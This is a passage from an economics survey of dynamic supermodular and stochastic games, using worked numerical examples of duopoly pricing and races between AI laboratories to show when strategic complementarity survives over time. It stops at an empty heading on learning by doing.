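| (∂²u_i/∂a_j∂k_j)(∂a_j*/∂k_i) | One's own state raises the rival's action, whose effect on one's payoff depends on the rival's state | The same |
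| (∂²u_i/∂a_i∂a_j)(∂a_i*/∂k_j)(∂a_j*/∂k_i) | The two states raise both actions, which are complements | The same |
| (∂²u_i/∂a_j²)(∂a_j*/∂k_i)(∂a_j*/∂k_j) | Both states raise the rival's action, and the second increase does more good than the first | Payoff convex in the rival's action, and actions that rise with the state |
| (∂u_i/∂a_j)(∂²a_j*/∂k_i∂k_j) | The rival's action responds more strongly to one state when the other is higher | Positive spillovers and an equilibrium that is supermodular in the state |

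Complementarity and rising actions determine the signs of the first five terms but not the last two. The convexity term is negative if each further unit of the rival's effort helps less, or hurts more, than the one before. The curvature term, in the last row, multiplies the spillover sign by the curvature of the rival's equilibrium action, so it is negative when the two have opposite signs.

One stage earlier, player i maximises u_i(a, k) + δV_i(f(a, k)), where f is the law of motion. For this to be another supermodular game, V_i(f(a, k)) needs increasing differences in today's variables. For any two of these, x and y, its cross partial is

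Σ_h (∂V_i/∂k_h)(∂²f_h/∂x∂y) + Σ_h Σ_l (∂²V_i/∂k_h∂k_l)(∂f_h/∂x)(∂f_l/∂y),

where f_h determines player h's part of the new state. The first sum is not negative if the law of motion is supermodular and V_i rises with both players' states. The second is not negative if the law of motion is increasing and V_i is both supermodular and convex in each state. With these properties in place, one can repeat the argument for the stage before, and so on back to the start.

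Spillovers therefore matter twice, since V_i falls with the rival's state when the rival's capability hurts player i. This second problem disappears if next year's capability is this year's capability plus this year's effort, because the second derivatives of f are then zero. But a laboratory's existing capability and its new effort then add to the same future stock, so the continuation value makes them complements only if it is convex in that stock, meaning that each extra unit of capability is worth at least as much as the last. If capability has diminishing returns, the stage payoff must contain enough complementarity to offset them.

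### Prices that are costly to change

Vives includes adjustment costs among his applications. The conditions can hold, for example, in a two-year price war between the two firms from the cost-then-price market. Both unit costs are now fixed at 2, and changing a price from last year's k_i to this year's p_i costs a firm (p_i − k_i)².

A firm's own price is a complement to its rival's price, with a cross partial of 1/2, and to its own past price, with a cross partial of 2. All other cross partials are zero. Profit rises in a straight line with the rival's price, so spillovers are positive and the convexity term is zero. This year's equilibrium price is

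p_i = 24/7 + (32k_i + 4k_j)/63.

This is linear in the state, so the curvature term is zero too, and the remaining two terms add up to 8/63 + 8/3969, or about 0.13. A firm whose rival charged a high price last year wants to charge a high price this year, and it saves on adjustment costs if its own price was already high. Since this year's prices become next year's state, future profits raise the complementarity of first-year prices from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.13δ. Vives and Vravosinos report Jun and Vives's finding that complementarity also survives without a fixed end when prices are costly to change.

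### Cutting costs and attracting customers

The original cost-then-price market also has positive spillovers and equilibrium prices that are linear in the state, but cost cuts there are substitutes because the market violates the first assumption.

To isolate the term that breaks complementarity, the state here is each firm's unit cost. (Measuring cost cuts instead reverses both states, which leaves the sign of their cross partial unchanged.) In a comparison market, firms invest to make their products more appealing, and each unit of appeal adds one unit of demand at any given prices. A one-unit increase in a firm's cost or appeal has the same effect on equilibrium prices, raising the firm's own price by 8/15 and its rival's by 2/15.

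| Effect on the cross partial of V_i | State is unit cost | State is appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's state raises own price | 2/15 | 2/15 |
| Rival's state raises rival's price | −4/15 | 0 |
| Both states raise both prices | 2/225 | 2/225 |
| Total | −28/225 | 32/225 |

The second row accounts for the entire difference. When a rival raises its price, a high cost hurts the firm more because the firm sells more units and pays that cost on each. The rival's price does not change the value of greater appeal, which adds one customer whatever the rival charges. Investments in appeal are therefore complements, while cost cuts are substitutes, even though the firms compete in prices the same way in both cases.

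To predict how firms respond to one another's research, a government would need to know which of these the research resembles. Substitutability also arises outside this market. *Investment and market dominance* (Athey and Schmutzler, 2001) relies on a result about strategic substitutes to study when a leading firm extends its lead through investment, in a model that includes patent races as a special case.

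### Negative spillovers in a race

Negative spillovers can reverse the result even if every pair of variables is complementary. Suppose two laboratories each decide in the first year whether to build a large data centre. Let k_i be 1 if laboratory i builds and 0 if it does not. A data centre is worth 1 in itself, after its cost. In the second year, each laboratory chooses an effort a_i, which adds

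a_i k_i k_j + a_i a_j/2 − a_i²/2 − 2a_j

to its payoff. The first term means that effort is directly productive only when both laboratories have built. One could imagine that a laboratory without a data centre has no use for the effort, and that one with the only data centre is safely ahead. The last term is the harm from the rival's effort.

Each laboratory's best effort is k_i k_j + a_j/2, so both choose an effort of 2 if both have built and 0 otherwise. A laboratory that has not built gets a payoff of 0 whether or not its rival has built. Building raises its payoff to 1 if its rival has not built, but lowers it to −1 if its rival has.

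This race violates only the assumption about spillovers. If the rival's effort added 2a_j to a laboratory's payoff instead of subtracting it, the laboratories would choose the same efforts as before, but each would get 7 once both had built. The table compares these two cases with a third, in which the rival's effort is harmful but each data centre makes effort more productive even without the other, so k_i + k_j replaces k_i k_j.

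| Productivity of effort | Rival's effort | Gain from building if the rival has not | Gain from building if the rival has |
|---|---|---|---|
| k_i k_j | Harmful | 1 | −1 |
| k_i k_j | Helpful | 1 | 7 |
| k_i + k_j | Harmful | −1 | 3 |

Complementarity survives in the third case despite the harm. Equilibrium effort is 2(k_i + k_j), which is linear in the state, so a new data centre always raises the rival's effort by two units. This harms the builder by the same amount whether or not the rival has built, so it doesn't affect complementarity. In the first case, a new data centre raises the rival's effort only if the rival has one too. If a government paid one laboratory not to build, the other would build in the first case but not in the third.

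Equilibrium actions are linear whenever payoffs are quadratic and no player reaches a limit on its actions. Races often don't meet these conditions. A laboratory that has given up makes no effort over a range of states, and the safety level in the race of Armstrong and colleagues cannot exceed 1. The square-root example of Lee and Wilde's patent race has no such limits, but its best responses are still nonlinear.

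### An assumption about the equilibrium itself

A modeller can choose a payoff function with complementary variables, but the curvature of the equilibrium depends on the solution. In a 2010 version of their paper, Watanabe and Yamashita make the same complaint about conditions on continuation values, which one can check only by working through the game stage by stage. Doing so already gives most of the answer that the theorem was supposed to provide.

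The curvature is also hard to judge by intuition. The slope of an equilibrium action depends on second derivatives of the payoffs, so its curvature depends on third derivatives, and economic reasoning rarely provides any information about those.

Sudden changes in behaviour are also a problem. Suppose a laboratory starts a crash programme once the two laboratories' combined capability reaches 3. If both are at 1, an extra unit for either one triggers the programme. If one is at 2 and the other at 1, the programme is already running and an extra unit has no effect. This response rises with the state but is neither continuous nor supermodular. Such jumps are common in games with several equilibria, because the lowest equilibrium can disappear as the state changes.

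Watanabe and Yamashita avoid the assumption by letting the next state be random. All the conditions in their finite-horizon theorem concern the stage payoffs and the probabilities of reaching each state. The central condition uses "increasing sets", which are sets of states that contain every state higher than any of their members. A player's higher action must raise the probability of reaching any such set by at least as much when rivals choose higher actions as when they choose lower ones.

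Under this condition, the curvature of the value function doesn't matter. If V_i rises with the state, its expected value is a constant plus a positively weighted sum of the probabilities of reaching increasing sets. Each probability has increasing differences in the players' actions, so the expected value does too. The proof must still show that V_i rises with the state, and this step uses positive spillovers again. Rivals choose higher actions in a higher state, and V_i might fall if those actions harmed player i.

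Their theorem guarantees an equilibrium in which actions and values both rise with the state, even if some stages have several equilibria. It does not establish Vives's other conclusion, that the value functions have increasing differences.

The condition on probabilities fails in the most ordinary kind of race, where each laboratory's progress depends on its own work and luck. Suppose each laboratory has a 50% chance of a breakthrough if it invests and none if it doesn't, and the outcomes are independent. The states in which at least one laboratory has made the breakthrough form an increasing set. Investing raises the probability of reaching this set by 50 percentage points if the rival does not invest, but by only 25 (from 50% to 75%) if the rival does.

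The same difficulty arises in Watanabe and Yamashita's own application, a market in which firms set prices and invest in the appeal of their products. Each firm's appeal depends only on its own investment, so the condition fails if the firms' luck is independent. Investments in appeal were still complements in the two-stage example above because the value function itself had increasing differences, as in Vives's theorem.

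### Changing what counts as a higher action

Reversing one player's order makes a two-player game of substitutes supermodular, but it doesn't make this race satisfy Vives's conditions, which require positive spillovers for both players. The reversal measures the second developer's action by its restraint instead of its effort, and its state by its distance from the goal. The first developer benefits from the second's restraint, so one spillover becomes positive, but the second developer still suffers from the first's effort. If the developers' efforts were already complements, the reversal also turns the game into one of substitutes.

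Reversing both orders changes the sign of both the spillover and the curvature, so their product stays the same. The spillover becomes positive because each developer benefits from the other's restraint. Restraint is a strategic complement if effort was one, but equilibrium restraint is the negative of equilibrium effort, so if effort is supermodular in the state, restraint has decreasing differences.

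Because of this reversal, the curvature term in a race with negative spillovers helps complementarity if equilibrium effort has decreasing differences in the two developers' capabilities. That is, a gain in one developer's capability raises the rival's effort by less when the rival is more capable.

Close races may well have the opposite property. Suppose a rival's effort is 10 minus the square of the gap in capability, so that it works hardest when the two developers are level. If a developer advances from 4 to 5 while its rival is at 4, the rival's effort falls from 10 to 9. If the rival is at 5, the same advance raises its effort from 9 to 10. The advance thus discourages a less capable rival and provokes a more capable one, which pushes the developers' investments towards being substitutes. Vives's theorem cannot be used to determine whether other effects compensate, because effort in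 this race sometimes falls as capability rises.

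## Conditions for monotone equilibria in games without a fixed end

Backward induction starts from a last stage, where players have no future to consider, but a technology race usually has no known last stage. Economists model such races as discounted stochastic games and need a different kind of proof to show that complementarity survives.

### Values that reproduce themselves

A discounted stochastic game has a set of states ω, a set of actions for each player, stage payoffs u_i(a, ω), a discount factor δ below one and a transition rule. The transition rule gives the probability of each possible state next period, given today's state and actions. A player's strategy is stationary if it uses the same Markov rule in every period. In an equilibrium in stationary strategies, player i's value satisfies

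V_i(ω) = max over a_i of { u_i(a, ω) + δE[V_i(ω′)] },

where the rivals follow their own equilibrium rules and E averages over the possible next states.

V_i appears on both sides. In a game with a last stage, one would already know the V_i on the right and could calculate the left from it. Without a last stage, one has to guess a value function for each player and treat it as the payoff from tomorrow on. This turns today's decision into a one-period game, called the auxiliary game, whose equilibrium payoffs form a new value function for each player. If the new functions equal the guesses, the guesses are a fixed point and the players' actions are an equilibrium of the whole game.

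A single decision maker can find the fixed point by repeating this procedure. Discounting shrinks the error in the guess each time, so the guesses converge from any starting point. With several players, a different guess also changes what rivals do today. This can change a player's payoff by more than the original error, so discounting alone doesn't guarantee convergence.

### Curtat's theorem

Curtat (1996), in *Markov equilibria of stochastic games with complementarities*, found conditions under which a fixed point exists. Vives and Vravosinos summarise them as follows.

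1. Stage payoffs are smooth and have complementarities, and each player's payoff rises with the rivals' actions and with the state.

2. Transition probabilities are smooth, have complementarities and are stochastically increasing. This means that higher actions, or a higher state today, make high states more likely tomorrow.

3. Payoffs and transition probabilities satisfy strict diagonal dominance, which means that the diminishing returns to a player's own action outweigh all its interactions with other actions.

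The game then has a monotone Markov equilibrium with stationary strategies. As Amir (2002) notes in *Complementarity and diagonal dominance in discounted stochastic games*, the strategies and values are also Lipschitz continuous, which limits how fast they can change with the state.

The first two assumptions serve the same purpose here as in Watanabe and Yamashita's finite-horizon proof. If the guessed value function rises with the state, the complementarities make the auxiliary game supermodular and its equilibrium actions rise with the state. Positive spillovers and increasing transitions then make the new value function rise with the state too, so the same argument applies in the next round.

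If each player has a single action, diagonal dominance of the payoffs means that

∂²u_i/∂a_i² + Σ_j ∂²u_i/∂a_i∂a_j < 0,

where the sum covers all rivals. In the price market with demand 10 − p_i + 0.5p_j, the left side is −2 + 0.5 = −1.5. A firm raises its price by only a quarter of any increase in its rival's, so the firms' reactions to each other die out and the equilibrium is unique. The condition also limits how far the equilibrium can move. If both unit costs rise by 1, the marginal payoff of each price rises by 1, and both prices rise by 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

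*A constructive study of Markov equilibria in stochastic games with strategic complementarities* (Balbus, Reffett and Woźny, 2014) explains why Curtat's proof needs the auxiliary game to have a unique equilibrium. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem that requires the new value function to change continuously with the guessed one. If the auxiliary game had several equilibria, a tiny change in the guess could make one of them disappear and cause the new value function to jump.

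### Removing diagonal dominance

Amir proved that a game with a known end has a unique Markov equilibrium if it satisfies diagonal dominance and conditions on monotonicity and supermodularity. The game is also dominance solvable, which means that players can find the equilibrium just by repeatedly ruling out strategies that are never worth using. A regulator could then predict behaviour without knowing which equilibrium the players expect.

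But diagonal dominance excludes the strongest complementarities, because it requires responses weaker than one for one. The condition fails in close contests in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, where the leader matches each change in the second team's safety one for one.

Watanabe and Yamashita do not need the condition because they restrict the game to finitely many states, actions and periods. If a stage has several equilibria, one can choose the greatest while working backwards from the last period. Because this takes finitely many steps, the proof does not need continuity, but it also cannot establish an equilibrium for a game without an end.

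### Least and greatest equilibria

Balbus and colleagues cover infinite-horizon games without requiring a unique equilibrium in each auxiliary game. They assume that payoffs lie between zero and some upper bound, that the players' actions are complements, and that each player's payoff rises with rivals' actions.

Their assumption about transitions is more unusual. In the worst state, 0, every player earns nothing forever. From any other state, the game either falls into state 0 or draws its next state from one of several lotteries. The players' actions affect the probability that each lottery is used, but not the odds within it. Each of these probabilities must be increasing and supermodular in the actions, so higher actions make the worst state less likely.

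The expected continuation value is then the sum of the lotteries' average values, each weighted by that lottery's probability. Those averages cannot be negative, so the sum is supermodular in the actions whatever the shape of the value function, which need not even rise with the state. Balbus and colleagues can therefore prove that equilibria exist without assuming complementarity between actions and states, though some of these equilibria may not be monotone. Their proof requires a condition on transitions that they describe as stronger than those of Curtat and Amir.

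They find the greatest equilibrium with the following algorithm.

1. Assign every player the highest possible value in every state except state 0, where the value is zero.

2. In each state, solve the auxiliary game with these continuation values and choose its greatest equilibrium.

3. Use the players' payoffs in that equilibrium as the new value function. These payoffs cannot exceed the initial values, which were the highest possible.

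4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Lower continuation values reduce the equilibrium actions, and lower actions by rivals reduce payoffs, so values and actions never rise from one round to the next. Since they cannot fall without limit, they converge.

5. The limit is the greatest stationary equilibrium.

To find the least equilibrium, one starts with a value of zero everywhere and chooses the least equilibrium of each auxiliary game. Values and actions then never fall from one iteration to the next. Any other stationary equilibrium lies between the two limits.

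For example, suppose two laboratories sell to the same market and each chooses low or high spending on development every year. A laboratory earns 10 in a year when its spending is low and 6 when it is high. New products keep customers interested, so the market has a 50% chance of surviving until the next year if both laboratories choose low spending, 70% if one chooses high spending and 95% if both do. If the market collapses, neither laboratory earns anything again. The discount factor is 0.9.

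Let V be the value of a surviving market to a laboratory. High spending changes a laboratory's payoff by 0.9 × 0.20 × V − 4 if its rival spends little, and by 0.9 × 0.25 × V − 4 if its rival spends heavily. In the auxiliary game, it is therefore an equilibrium for both laboratories to spend little if V is at most 22.2, and for both to spend heavily if V is at least 17.8.

| Round | Spending, from the top | Value, from the top | Spending, from the bottom | Value, from the bottom |
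|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 100.0 | – | 0.0 |
| 1 | High | 91.5 | Low | 10.0 |
| 2 | High | 84.2 | Low | 14.5 |
| 3 | High | 78.0 | Low | 16.5 |
| Limit | High | 41.4 | Low | 18.2 |

The starting value of 100 is what a laboratory would be worth if it earned 10 every year forever. Both limits are equilibria, and each laboratory is worth more than twice as much in the greater one.

An infinite horizon can also create equilibria that no fixed horizon allows. Suppose the market has a 90% chance of surviving, instead of 95%, when both laboratories spend heavily. High spending then changes a laboratory's payoff by 0.18V − 4 whatever the rival does, so it is worthwhile only if V exceeds 22.2. If the laboratories know that the market will close in a particular year, however distant, V never rises above 18.2 and they always spend little. If there is no closing date, spending heavily forever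 is also an equilibrium, because V is then 31.6 for each laboratory. So diagonal dominance, which holds for the spending decisions in this version, does not guarantee a unique equilibrium when the horizon is infinite.

Balbus and colleagues also prove a comparative-statics result, which they believe is the first for infinite-horizon games with complementarities. If a policy change, such as a subsidy, increases both payoffs and the gain from higher actions, the actions and values in the least and greatest equilibria rise or stay the same. This result does need complementarity between actions and states, but one should require it only among states above 0. Actions don't affect payoffs in state 0, so including that state would imply that a higher action never reduces a player's current payoff.

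In the example with a survival probability of 95%, a subsidy of 1 a year for each laboratory that spends heavily eliminates the low equilibrium. Low spending by both is now an equilibrium of the auxiliary game only if V is at most 16.7, but V would be 18.2. When the algorithm starts from the bottom, the laboratories switch to high spending in the fifth round, and their value then rises to 48.3.

### Games with very many players

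Other theorems concern populations so large that no individual affects the whole. Adlakha and Johari (2010), in *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Complementarities*, assume that each player responds to the long-run distribution of the other players' states. For instance, a computer owner might choose how much to spend on security given how well protected other computers usually are. If a player's own state and this distribution are complements, the equilibria in which actions rise with a player's own state include a smallest and a largest one. Players can reach the smallest by starting in the lowest state and repeatedly choosing the best strategy as if the current distribution would last.

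Balbus, Dziewulski and colleagues (2022), in *Markov distributional equilibrium dynamics in games with complementarities and no aggregate risk*, study the population's whole path instead of only its long-run state. In their opening example, people care about their wealth and consumption relative to others'. Meeting a richer person lowers one's payoff, so spillovers are negative, but the game still has complementarities within and between periods. People who expect others to be richer in the next period have more reason to invest now.

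Negative spillovers are less of a problem here because no single person can change the distribution. A person may be worse off in a richer society, but that does not reduce their return on investing, since society will be just as rich whether or not they invest. In a race between a few AI developers, however, each developer's investment can change what the others do next year, so each must take the others' reactions into account. Adlakha and Johari acknowledge that an approximation based on a large population is questionable when there are few firms.

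### When a rival's effort is harmful

The theorems for games with few players all require each player's payoff to rise with rivals' actions. This condition appears in work by Curtat, by Watanabe and Yamashita, and by Balbus and colleagues. Balbus, Reffett and Woźny's *Markov Stationary Equilibria in Stochastic Supermodular Games* (2012) uses it in a version with private information. Vives's theorem for a fixed number of stages also depends on the sign of this spillover.

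The assumption of positive spillovers is harder to drop than the assumption of complementarity within a period. For symmetric equilibria of symmetric games, Balbus and colleagues can assume diminishing returns instead of complementarity between players' actions. This lets them include private contributions to a public good, where a person has less reason to contribute when others contribute more. But they still need each contribution to benefit everyone else.

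They do relax the condition of positive spillovers in a game between a government that sets taxes and households that invest. More investment leaves less for consumption today, so it does not always benefit the government. Near the equilibrium, though, the households have balanced this cost against their own future gain. The government shares their interests and has its own additional reasons to value the future, so it benefits from a little more investment. Developers who want to beat each other do not share interests in this way.

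The market example shows what can go wrong if high spending by one laboratory now takes away customers worth 6 a year to the other. The survival probabilities remain 50%, 70% and 95%, so the laboratories' spending decisions are still complements in the auxiliary game. Leaving aside random choices, the stationary equilibria are as follows.

| Effect of a rival's high spending | Without a subsidy | With a subsidy of 1 for high spending |
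|---|---|---|
| No direct harm | Both low, or both high | Both high |
| A loss of 6 | Both low | One high and one low |

With harm and a subsidy, the market is worth 18.9 to the laboratory that spends heavily, which is enough to justify the expense. The other laboratory loses customers every year, so the market is worth only 10.8 to it, and it has little reason to spend to keep the market alive. If a government paid the heavy spender to spend little in every future year, the other laboratory would stop losing customers and start spending heavily. The laboratories' long-run policies are therefore strategic substitutes, even though their spending decisions within a year are complements for any given continuation value.

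This case has no greatest or least equilibrium, because a different laboratory spends heavily in each of the two equilibria. The algorithm also fails to converge when started from the top. Values fall until high spending by both laboratories is no longer an equilibrium of the auxiliary game. Both then spend little, which stops the losses and raises the values, so high spending returns and the values fall again.

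### Choosing an order for the state

Choosing a different natural order for states and actions does not solve the problem. The theorems that produce monotone equilibria for few players require that higher actions by rivals make higher states more likely, and that every player benefit from a higher state. A race between two developers does not satisfy both requirements under any of the natural orders.

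| What counts as a higher state | What counts as a higher action | Do higher actions raise the state? | Does everyone benefit from a higher state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capability for either developer | Effort by both | Yes | No, because a rival's capability is harmful |
| A larger lead for the first developer | Effort by both | Only the first developer's | No, because the second developer loses |
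| A larger lead for the first developer | Effort by the first, restraint by the second | Yes | No, because the second developer loses |
| A greater distance from the goal for either developer | Restraint by both | Yes | No, because a developer's own distance is harmful |

If only the lead matters, the difficulty is unavoidable because a larger lead for one developer is a smaller lead for the other. The two developers rank the states in opposite ways, so no single order suits both.

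A stock of shared knowledge would fit better, since everyone's research can add to it and everyone can benefit. The safety knowledge in Fudenberg and Koh's AI race might be an example. But the transition probabilities must also have increasing differences, and they do not if laboratories search separately for the same safety technique, as with the independent breakthroughs described earlier. The condition holds only if the laboratories' research builds on each other's results.

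### What a winner-take-all ending does

Suppose two laboratories have independent chances a₁ and a₂ of making a breakthrough this year, and the race ends when either succeeds. It ends this year with probability

a₁ + a₂ − a₁a₂,

whose cross partial is −1. If "finished" is the higher state, effort makes it more likely but with decreasing differences. If "still running" is the higher state, its probability is (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), which has a cross partial of +1 but falls with effort. Neither order makes the transition both increasing and supermodular.

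One can still calculate the interaction directly. Let P be the prize and W the value to a laboratory of being in the race next year, and suppose that a coin toss decides the winner if both succeed in the same year. Before the cost of its effort, the first laboratory's expected payoff is

(a₁ − a₁a₂/2)P + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)δW.

The cross partial is δW − P/2. There is only one prize, so W cannot exceed P/2 in a symmetric race. With δ below one, the cross partial is negative, so this year's efforts are strategic substitutes when W is held fixed.

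This is consistent with Lee and Wilde's patent race, in which spending rates are strategic complements. Time is continuous in their race, so two firms have almost no chance of succeeding at the same instant, and the negative interaction disappears. The complementarity comes from W, which falls if a rival will be more active for the rest of the race. A firm in that race would spend less if a rival slowed down permanently, but it would hardly respond to a one-month pause. An agreement on a brief pause therefore cannot rely on the complementarity that a permanent commitment would produce.

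The transition assumption is easier to satisfy when the future depends on every laboratory succeeding than when it depends on at least one succeeding. Suppose an accident at either of two laboratories would end the industry. Each has a 90% chance of avoiding an accident if it takes precautions and an 80% chance if it does not, and the risks are independent. The industry's chance of survival is 64% if neither takes precautions, 72% if one does and 81% if both do. A laboratory's precautions therefore raise the chance of survival by 8 percentage points if its rival takes none and by 9 if its rival also takes precautions.

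If a higher action means more precaution, this race satisfies the transition assumption of Balbus and colleagues, with the accident as the worst state. Spillovers are also positive if a cautious laboratory leaves more customers to its rival. The theorem could then apply, as long as current profits don't make precautions strong enough substitutes to violate its payoff conditions. But precautions must affect the future only through the risk of an accident. If a laboratory that takes fewer precautions this year also gains a technical lead that lasts into next year, its rival's precautions affect the lead as well as survival, and the problem of ordering the lead returns.

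All these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a race that violates them may still have a monotone equilibrium or strategic complements. In Lee and Wilde's race, rivals harm each other and increasing differences hold only in logarithms, but spending rates are complements. The market with harmful spending and no subsidy also has an equilibrium, in which both laboratories spend little. If a condition fails, one therefore has to solve the particular race to find out whether efforts are substitutes and whether one developer will undo another's slowdown.

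## Adjustment costs and learning by doing as sources of reversal

Adjustment costs and learning by doing are both common, and either can make a firm's response to its rival change direction over time. Output, staff and equipment are expensive to change quickly, and firms get better at making a product by making it. Economists have solved games with each feature in enough detail to compare firms' immediate responses to each other with their later ones.

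### Responding now and responding later

One-shot complementarity concerns actions that players choose at the same time. Intertemporal complementarity means that a higher state of one player today raises the rival's later action, while intertemporal substitutability means that it lowers that action. Vives and Vravosinos distinguish both kinds of complementarity from contemporaneous complementarity, which in Vives's theorem means that a player's value function has increasing differences in the players' states.

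These properties need not go together, as the two-year price market shows. Each firm sells 10 − p_i + 0.5p_j units at a unit cost of 2. When prices are costly to change, a firm charges about 0.06 more this year if its rival charged 1 more last year, which is intertemporal complementarity.

Now let prices change freely and make output costly to change instead. A firm that sold h_i units last year and sells x_i this year pays (x_i − h_i)², perhaps for hiring or overtime. Its best price this year is

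p_i = 8 + 0.375p_j − 0.5h_i.

Prices within the year are still strategic complements, since a firm raises its price by 0.375 for each unit by which its rival does. But last year's sales depended on last year's prices, k_i and k_j, and solving the two firms' equations together gives

p_i = 4.8 + (26k_i − 4k_j)/55.

If a firm's rival charged 1 more last year, the firm charges about 0.07 less this year. The rival's high price sent the firm extra customers, so it already has the staff to serve a large market, and shrinking would be costly. This lowers its price by 0.25. The rival lost customers and finds it expensive to win them back, so it charges more, and the firm responds by raising its own price by 0.19. The net effect is a cut of about 0.06, which the firms' further reactions to each other increase to about 0.07.

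Both firms can foresee this in the first year. The following results hold if they do not discount the future and can choose their first prices without an adjustment cost.

| Costly to change | Effect of a rival's price last year on one's own price this year | First-year price | Second-year price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Price | +0.06 | 8.08 | 8.05 |
| Output | −0.07 | 7.90 | 7.96 |

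Prices in the same year remain strategic complements in the last row. Future profits raise the complementarity of first-year prices from 0.5 to 0.87, because a firm that gains many customers from an expensive rival has more reason to charge a high price itself and avoid shrinking later. So if a regulator persuaded one firm to raise its price this year, the other would also raise its price this year, but would charge less next year than it otherwise would.

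### Calendars and rules in a long duopoly

Jun and Vives (2004), in *Strategic incentives in dynamic duopoly*, study this problem without a last period. Time is continuous, and two firms discount the future at rate r. Each firm's state y_i is its current price or output, and the firm chooses u_i, the speed at which y_i changes. The firm earns revenue R_i(y_1, y_2), net of production costs, and pays an adjustment cost that is zero when y_i is constant and rises increasingly steeply with the speed of change.

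If both firms follow open-loop strategies, the long-run outcome is the same as in the one-shot game. Once the firms have stopped adjusting, a very small and slow change costs almost nothing, and the rival does not respond to it because its plan is fixed in advance. Staying put is therefore optimal only if a small change would bring in no extra revenue, which is the condition for a one-shot equilibrium.

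Under Markov strategies, the rival does respond. Suppose a firm permanently raises its state by a small amount. The rival's state starts to move at rate ∂u_j/∂y_i and, because the rival also reacts to its own state, settles at a new level. The firm gains nothing further from such a change when

∂R_i/∂y_i + (∂R_i/∂y_j)(∂u_j/∂y_i)/(r − ∂u_j/∂y_j) = 0.

The first term is the one-shot incentive. The fraction multiplying ∂R_i/∂y_j is the discounted average change in the rival's state per unit change in one's own state.

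The denominator is positive in any stable equilibrium, so two signs determine the firm's strategic incentive: whether a higher state for one firm helps or hurts the other, and whether a higher state for one firm raises or lowers its rival's later action. The firms end up with higher states than in the one-shot game if the product of these signs is positive, and lower states if it is negative. This result holds for symmetric, stable equilibria when the one-shot equilibrium is unique.

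Jun and Vives find the signs by solving the linear-quadratic case, in which revenue is (a − by_i + cy_j)y_i and the adjustment cost is λ/2 times the squared speed of change. They find exactly one symmetric, stable equilibrium in which each firm's action is a linear function of the two states.

| Firms choose | Costly to change | Effect of a higher state on the rival's revenue | Effect of a higher state on the rival's later action | Long-run outcome compared with the one-shot game |
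|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Output | Lowers it | Lowers it | Higher output |
| Quantities | Price | Lowers it | Raises it | Lower output |
| Prices | Price | Raises it | Raises it | Higher prices |
| Prices | Output | Raises it | Lowers it | Lower prices |

In the one-shot game, whether firms' actions are complements or substitutes depends on whether they compete in prices or quantities. Across periods, it depends only on which variable is costly to change, under either type of competition. Output that is costly to change leads to intertemporal substitutability and tougher competition, while prices that are costly to change lead to intertemporal complementarity and softer competition.

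The first and third rows keep the one-shot sign because a firm's adjustment cost in those rows depends only on its own action. The firm sets the marginal cost of adjustment equal to the marginal value of its own state, so a higher rival state speeds up the firm's action exactly when it makes the firm's own state more valuable. The intertemporal sign therefore matches the contemporaneous one. In the other two rows, each firm's action also imposes adjustment costs on its rival. For instance, a price cut forces the rival to shrink. The equilibrium action then depends on both firms' marginal values, and the extra term outweighs the contemporaneous complementarity. The cross partial of the continuation value is enough to predict how firms respond this period, but not how they will respond next period.

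A technology race is closest to the first row if developers compete in capacity, since a rival's researchers and data centres harm a developer and take time to build or dismantle. Each developer then builds more than it would if both committed to fixed schedules in advance, because having a large capacity discourages the rival from expanding.

### A solved case

Jun and Vives give a numerical example of price competition in which changing output is costly. Each firm sells 2/3 − (4/3)p_i + (2/3)p_j units, where p_i is its own price and p_j is its rival's. The adjustment-cost parameter λ is 0.1 and the discount rate is 0.05. In the one-shot game, a firm's best response rises by a quarter of any increase in its rival's price, and the equilibrium price is 1/3. Under Markov strategies, the long-run price is 0.3177, which is below the one-shot price.

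Their equations also give the equilibrium rule, which is approximately

u_i = −4.08(p_i − 0.3177) − 0.61(p_j − 0.3177).

The second coefficient captures the reversal. If the rival's price is 0.01 too high, a firm lowers its own price at a rate of 0.0061 per unit of time. If a firm permanently cut its price by 0.01, its rival would charge about 0.0015 more on a discounted average. At a price of 0.3177, the benefit from the rival's higher price exactly offsets the revenue the firm gives up by charging less than its one-shot best price.

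Each firm cuts its price to get softer treatment from its rival, but neither gets it because both cut. Prices end up 4.7% below the one-shot level, and revenue ends up 2.5% below. Jun and Vives liken the outcome to two firms that each try to act as the leader in a market with room for only one leader.

Under the same rule, the gap between the two prices shrinks at a rate of 4.08 − 0.61 = 3.47, so it halves every 0.2 units of time. Firms that start in unequal positions end up equal, so a temporary intervention in this market has no permanent effect on either firm. The path can still be uneven. If one firm starts at 0.7 and the other at 0.4, the lower price falls below 0.314 before rising back to 0.3177.

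### How far the result reaches

The size of the effect depends mostly on how similar the products are. Jun and Vives derive demand from a utility function in which a parameter C runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. When adjustment costs are tiny, the long-run price is below the one-shot price by 0.13% at C = 0.1, 4.73% at C = 0.5 (the value in the solved case) and 35.58% at C = 0.95. With λ = 100 and a discount rate of 10%, the gap at C = 0.95 is still about 21%.

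The effect persists as adjustment costs approach zero, although it disappears when they are exactly zero. Lower adjustment costs make a firm react more strongly to both its rival's price and its own, and the long-run outcome depends on the ratio of these reactions. The effect shrinks towards zero when firms care very little about the future, or when adjustment costs become very large, because the rival then hardly changes its price.

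Unequal adjustment costs matter more. Jun and Vives show that complementarity can return if only one firm has them. In the two-year market, suppose only firm 1 finds output costly to change. If it charges 1 more in the first year, its output falls, it charges more in the second year as well, and firm 2 follows by charging 0.14 more. Firm 1 therefore has a reason to raise its first-year price. But if firm 2 charges 1 more in the first year, firm 1's output rises and it charges 0.28 less in the second. A race between a developer that owns its data centres and one that rents computing power by the month could be similarly lopsided, with expansion by one provoking the opposite response to expansion by the other.

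Responding to a rival's state can also make competition less fierce than following a schedule fixed in advance. *Strategic Irreversible Investment* (Steg 2024) studies firms that can add capital but never remove it. Each firm wants to wait for better information about the market, but also to invest before its rivals do. With simpler strategies, the firms rush to invest until the expected profit from investing is zero. When strategies depend on current capital stocks, firms can credibly react to a rival that rushes, which deters rushing and keeps waiting worthwhile. In Jun and Vives's market, where output is costly to adjust, a firm gains by moving early because its rival will yield, whereas in Steg's model the prospect of a reaction removes that gain.

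### Learning by doing

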